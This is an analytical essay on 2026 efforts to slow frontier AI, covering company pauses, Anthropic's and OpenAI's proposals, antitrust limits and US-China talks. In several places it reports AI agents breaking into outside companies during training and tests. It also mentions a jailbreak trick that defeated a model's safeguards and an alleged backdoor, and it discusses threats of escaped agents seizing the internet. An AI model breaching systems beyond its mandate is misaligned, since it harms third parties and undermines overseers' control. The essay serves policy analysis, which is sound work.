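The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that other companies disclosed soon afterward. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

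OpenAI responded by stopping some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. It then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose behavior had worried the company's researchers.

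OpenAI did all this without any promise from its rivals, when Anthropic was only a few weeks behind. This is evidence against the claim that close competitors never dare to slow down. However, OpenAI was trying to contain agents that had already attacked outsiders. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals do, so its pauses are weaker evidence of whether it would hold back to avoid a danger that all companies share.

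### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12, Amodei proposed a broader slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

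He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, staff from an outside organization such as METR with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

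Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the July letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a Muse model over safety concerns.

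Embedded evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check by revealing secret progress before a release, though they would not slow anyone down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that neither is giving them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

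On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was the broadest joint commitment of the year and included companies that had not offered to slow down. But it had no legal force, and its reported terms set no limit on how capable AI could become or how quickly.

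### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

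He called six weeks a substantial concession, given how close the companies were. On Epoch's trend, six weeks of progress equals about 1.7 points, nearly all of the two-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Anthropic probably lost less ground than that, because it delayed only one stage of work on one model. It had released new versions of two other models, Fable and Mythos, on November 9.

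Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

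Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that period.

The wait is meant to limit the feedback from automated AI research. With a 14-day wait, a company could put at most about 26 generations of models to work in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce this to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. At present, each wait would only delay a company's use of its newest model by some weeks, and the company could keep using older ones. The wait would matter far more if companies could build a new generation in days.

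A waiting period required by law would also preserve the gap between companies. If every company had to wait 90 days, one that finished its model seven weeks before a rival could still start using it seven weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI could surpass people, and these limits could be raised as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They argued that even a system that shared human aims might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

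OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

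A lower score is better. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he recognized that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that they included about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. By the formula above, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

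Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. OpenAI's models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics once they scored below 0.8, and began solving long-standing mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which. He wants developers to agree not to cross shared limits until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

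Scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own internal systems, which its rivals do not have. Outsiders cannot verify the results, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second will score 1.00. Companies could correct for this by scoring predictions per character, but they would still need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on.

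Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI built them almost three years apart and in that time learned to train models that reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Companies could comply with a limit on perplexity and keep racing in reasoning, much as navies complied with the limits on battleships and raced in cruisers.

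The measure still has some support. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track and build limits around. Her colleague thought it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but thezvi complains that the company has not named a specific test.

OpenAI's ceiling would affect the gap differently from Anthropic's wait. The leader would have to stop at a common ceiling until its safeguards improved, while the others could catch up. OpenAI would give up a real advantage if it were ahead in pretraining, and much less if it were behind. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is ahead, because other developers' scores are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

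### What the companies have agreed to

Most restraint so far has been unilateral. The table lists unilateral restraint separately from promises that another company matched and from limits that would bind several companies.

| Measure | Who has adopted it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses in August and September | OpenAI | unilateral |
| Halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | unilateral |
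| Six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | unilateral |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | matched promise |
| White House accord | six companies | joint but voluntary |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | nobody (Anthropic's proposal) | binding law |
| Limits based on perplexity | nobody (OpenAI's proposal) | joint limit, enforcement undecided |

No company has given up development on condition that another does the same. One reason is antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between companies to delay better products could resemble a cartel. A company may legally slow down by itself, but if it offers to slow down provided its rival does too, and the rival accepts, a court might find that they have made an illegal agreement.

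Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. By September 20 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including these remarks.

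The law therefore discourages conditional promises, the kind that close rivals can most safely make. Unconditional promises carry less legal risk but put a company at a disadvantage if nobody follows. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to organize safety talks in the meantime. Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a legal limit have not conspired to set it.

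### Did near-equality bring the companies together?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for common rules, for reasons that depend on having close rivals. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work without loss of commercial advantage. A company with a two-year lead would need such coordination much less.

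OpenAI also wrote that it wanted many companies to succeed and did not want a race with one winner, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. If the case for parity is right, we would expect this from a company that can't count on winning, but a company facing criticism over concentrated power would also want to say it.

Parity does not explain why Amodei came to support slowing down when he did. Leads had typically been short before 2026, yet in February Anthropic responded to competition by weakening its pledge to pause. The evidence of danger did change over the summer. Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He gave two reasons for changing course, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and neither depends on how close the companies are.

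The incidents do not explain everything either. Google's and Meta's models had also broken into other companies' systems, but neither company responded with proposals like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had the most serious incident and stopped the most work, but Anthropic's November measures are harder to attribute to an incident, since Amodei said none had caused the delay.

Public and internal pressure probably contributed. More than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down, and skilled researchers can choose among several employers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works for others. If he is right, close competition for staff can spread precautions as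 well as discourage them. thezvi objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

Some critics see the proposals as an attempt to protect the leading companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Sacks argued that such a low threshold would burden startups that adapt existing models. If his account of the lobbying is accurate, it is a good reason to distrust the threshold, but it does not explain why OpenAI would halt its own training or withhold a new model.

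Anthropic's position in the race may also have influenced its proposals. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning, while OhmyNews noted that Amodei's November essay appeared just as Gemini was catching up. A company whose lead is shrinking has the most to gain from a rule that preserves the companies' ranking, such as the legal wait Amodei proposed. The Joint Chiefs recognized the same incentive with atomic weapons in 1946. But Amodei has been concerned about AI risk since at least 2016, so commercial interest may not be his only motive.

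Google's releases are the clearest sign of how little the companies have coordinated. While OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some of their work, Google launched its four Gemini 4 models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. With three or more companies near the front, if two slow down, another may pass them. Nobody had offered Google a binding agreement, so the launch doesn't show that it rejected joint limits.

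Other critics think the steps are too small even if every company adopts them. Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81 billion in November. In thezvi's view, the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are far from adequate. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But that reason applies to America stopping alone, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

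## The United States and China: does a lead or a tie help the talks?

President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments started an official dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promised to slow development. Some Americans think China will bargain seriously only if the United States is far ahead. Their critics think trying to get further ahead makes a bargain harder to reach.

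### Close in models, far apart in chips

American estimates of the US lead over China in AI models differ widely. In April Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, put it at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. In May Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put it at several months or more. In September Trump claimed at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The lead probably had not grown that much since April. Three weeks before Trump spoke, the Chinese security scholar Xiao Qian (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by showing how close Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had come to American ones.

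The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The overall gap is smaller because Chinese developers also use American chips. By another estimate in the paper, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. A ratio of ten to one is therefore only a rough estimate.

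A country with a tenth of the chips can be only months behind because no single American model gets the benefit of the whole US advantage in computing power. American computing power is split among several competing companies, which also need it to serve their customers. By comparison, suppose two developers used their chips in the same way, and better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level to a third each year. The developer with a tenth as much computing power would reach that level about two years after the other.

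Chinese developers have also found ways around their shortage. Anthropic says some use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Others smuggle or rent American chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in stressing what they copy, though it also credits them with world-class talent.

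### What each gap would mean for an agreement

If both countries paused at their present levels, the gap in models would decide who was ahead during the pause, and the gap in computing power would largely decide what happened if the pause collapsed. A secret Chinese program would take longer to gain a dangerous lead because it would have far fewer chips, as in Gan's model. An American program could restart with perhaps ten times as much computing power. This should make Washington less afraid of Chinese cheating and Beijing more afraid of American cheating. Beijing would have still more to fear if the pause allowed both countries to keep building data centers, since the Huawei estimate implies that Nvidia's advantage in output will double in a year, from 25 to one to 50 to one.

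A ceiling on model capability would require the United States to give up its lead, which is a smaller sacrifice if the lead is six months than if it is two years. A limit on chips would be much harder to agree. An equal limit at China's level would require the United States to shut down most of its data centers, and one at the American level would not restrict China for years. A freeze would preserve an American advantage in chips of about ten to one, which is worse for China than the four-to-one ratio in missiles that the Soviet Union refused to freeze in 1964. The two countries are closer to equal in capability than in chips, but a limit on capability would be harder to verify.

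### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, and thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Democracies could use that time to set rules for advanced AI. Anthropic also expects the lead to attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing, and it concludes that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

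As evidence of the danger, it points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. These are good reasons to worry about a powerful Chinese model, but they do not show that a larger American lead would make Chinese developers more careful. A company that is further behind may cut more corners to catch up.

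Anthropic also says little about what China would get in return. In its account, democracies need a lead to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but China has to find the terms acceptable too. The paper also rejects the idea that either side can win the competition for good. If that is right, China could be two years behind and still hope to catch up, so it would have less reason to accept whatever the leader offers.

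The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It recommends extending the lead to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. It also wants the government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of very fast progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

IFP proposes fairly mild restraint. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into applying the AI they already had. Progress might still be much faster than today. A leader could accept this more readily than a full stop, and perhaps a laggard could too. But IFP would at the same time tighten the export controls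 that China most resents.

Bessent has argued most bluntly that its lead gives the United States leverage. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He may be right that a leading China would see little reason to negotiate, but the same reasoning applies to the United States. In September, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

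A lead gives a government time to be careful, but the government must want to use it that way. Trump believed the United States had a longer lead than Bessent or Anthropic had estimated in the spring, and he treated that lead as a reason to keep going.

### The case against widening the gap

To China, joint restraint combined with American export controls could look like an agreement to stay behind. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage, according to the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article calls nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing might take the same view of computing power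 and reject a freeze on chips, but this is a guess because the Chinese government has not published its terms for limiting AI. In September Xiao complained that Beijing had yet to set out clear objectives for the dialogue, which left the Americans to shape the agenda.

Xiao mainly argues that each government's actions undercut its offer to cooperate. Washington asks to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. After Kimi K3 came out, American officials debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry called such proposals hegemonic. A Chinese government database then listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao recommends that the governments avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks and start with dangers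 from terrorists and criminals, where their interests overlap most.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They suggest that, on the usual view, each state might get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival 0. They think these numbers overstate the benefits of racing, because a state that wins by rushing might lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone with it. They therefore lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of a joint race to 1.

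With those numbers, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize ways to change the rival's behavior, including further benefits from cooperation and penalties for cheating. They also argued that no real race was under way in 2025, partly because many developers still published their best models. That evidence has weakened because, by May 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models private.

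In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) raises a related problem with Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies that would exclude China, share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Ryan argues that the coalition could not see what was happening in the laboratories that worried it most, and that the countries outside it would have had no part in writing the rules.

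Events in November were a modest test of whether export controls ruin talks. On November 15, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the State Department announced an agreement with nine partner countries to protect AI supply chains and prevent the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The next day the Commerce Department restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed. According to VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centers that rent Chinese companies the equivalent of more than about 330 such chips. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, helped direct work on the rule.

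A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised a response, but the summit still went ahead two days later. Neither leader had to risk much in the talks. An agreement to pause would require much more trust, and new restrictions in the week of a summit are unlikely to build it. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at President Biden's National Security Council, blamed the rule on a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy. If domestic politics can produce new controls that quickly, China has reason to doubt an American promise to relax them.

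The controls may also become less effective over time. Trump acknowledged in November that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will threaten the American advantage, and notes that China still cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers. If both are right, the controls will preserve that advantage for some years, and their value for an agreement depends on how the United States uses that time.

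### What either country could check

A large data center is hard to hide because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, much as they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors or trusted devices would have to determine what the chips had computed, preferably without revealing a company's methods.

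Training a frontier model currently takes so many chips that a secret program would be hard to conceal. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a developer needs about 130,000 chips to train a model of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. With 330 chips, it would need almost a century. But if better methods cut the computation required by two-thirds each year, then after three years fewer than 5,000 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days. An agreement that relied on watching the largest data centers would have to become stricter every year to provide the same protection.

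IFP wants CAISI and industry to develop the missing tools through a joint consortium. The consortium would build sites for testing verification hardware and at least one data center designed so that outsiders could check all of its activity. IFP also asks American intelligence agencies to work out how to monitor computing power abroad without the other country's help. This would be the closest equivalent to the satellites that made the 1972 missile agreements possible, though monitoring computing power would be much harder than counting missile silos.

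Export controls hinder this work but could also help it. Chips that reach Chinese developers through smugglers or foreign data centers are harder to trace than chips sold openly, and Chinese-made chips leave no American sales records. But the November rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers more closely, which could produce useful records of who controls which chips. IFP separately wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold.

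Detecting a violation is also useful only if the violator faces consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and suggest economic sanctions as a starting point. The United States already denies China its best chips, which leaves it less to threaten. It could offer to relax these controls in return for compliance, but that would strengthen the party it fears might cheat.

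Ryan recalls that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that had taken a decade to produce. Ryan sees this as a reason to start work on AI verification early.

### Sabotage in place of parity

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state saw a rival trying to build superintelligence, it could secretly sabotage the project, openly attack it over computer networks, or as a last resort bomb its data centers. Each state would expect this and hold back. A country that was behind in models and chips could still deter the leader if it could reach the leader's data centers, so restraint would depend on the two sides being similarly vulnerable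 to attack rather than on parity in AI capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that sabotage might delay the most dangerous projects and give researchers more time for safety. They doubt the delay would last, because sabotage can stop a data center but not the spread of better methods and chips, which would eventually let smaller and more scattered facilities do the same work.

Defenses could also improve until hacking and sabotage were unlikely to succeed. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, and a government might have to decide whether to fire them based on an uncertain report about what a building contained. Deterrence also requires each government to understand in advance which projects its rival would attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states preparing to sabotage one another might build AI systems more inclined to seek power, because those systems would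 have to prevail over an enemy.

The threat is probably less equal than its name suggests. China has fewer chips, so losing a large data center would set it back proportionally more, and the country with better AI may be better at both hacking and defending against it. Sabotage would resemble parity only if each side could reliably do enough damage whether it was ahead or behind. Even then, each government would still have to find out what the other was building, and would have less time to resolve a mistake.

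### What the talks produced

The two countries held one official dialogue on AI under President Biden, in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that little further cooperation followed. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

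After the US-China summit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his officials said Xi had agreed to the new name. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue but went on calling the technology artificial intelligence (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Its spokesman also called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had ruled that out, writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

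The White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Xiao had suggested starting more simply, by having each country's agencies name someone to call in an emergency.

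The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This could matter for a later agreement, because countries that agree to limit capability need a common way to measure it. But exchanging methods does not require either country to share its test results or to delay the release of a model that fails.

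Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ more. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions alone. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. However, neither government has defined a major military action or explained how anyone could check the software that carries one out.

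| | American account | Chinese account | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence | under way |
| Incident channel | agreed in September | agreed in September | not working as of mid-November |
| Testing methods | Bessent expects an exchange | general call to work together on safety | no published result |
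| Military decisions | humans always involved | AI to stay under human control | nothing in writing |
| Slower development | Trump refuses | no offer to slow down | no agreement |

### Why the two governments talked

Bessent says China agreed to talk because the United States was ahead. China did accept an American proposal for an alert system, but it had its own reasons to want one and gave up nothing to get it. Berkowitz instead reads the deal as an American admission that China was a serious competitor. The timing fits that reading, since the Washington summit followed the summer in which Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley. But Washington first responded to the narrowing gap by talking about theft and sanctions.

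Fear of accidents explains the content of the agreements better than either account. Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or criminals. These dangers threaten both countries, regardless of which is ahead. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A warning channel lets governments cooperate on such problems without changing the gap between them, so they don't have to settle who is ahead or by how much.

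Limits on development would change the American lead or fix it in place, and Trump's position on such limits is clear. Global Times reported that, the day after returning to the subject of joint safeguards with Xi, he told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes that has reason to race whether his country is ahead, tied or behind. Trump's confidence in the American lead may have made him less interested in restraint, but a smaller lead would not have changed his mind unless he also came to doubt that the race was worth winning.
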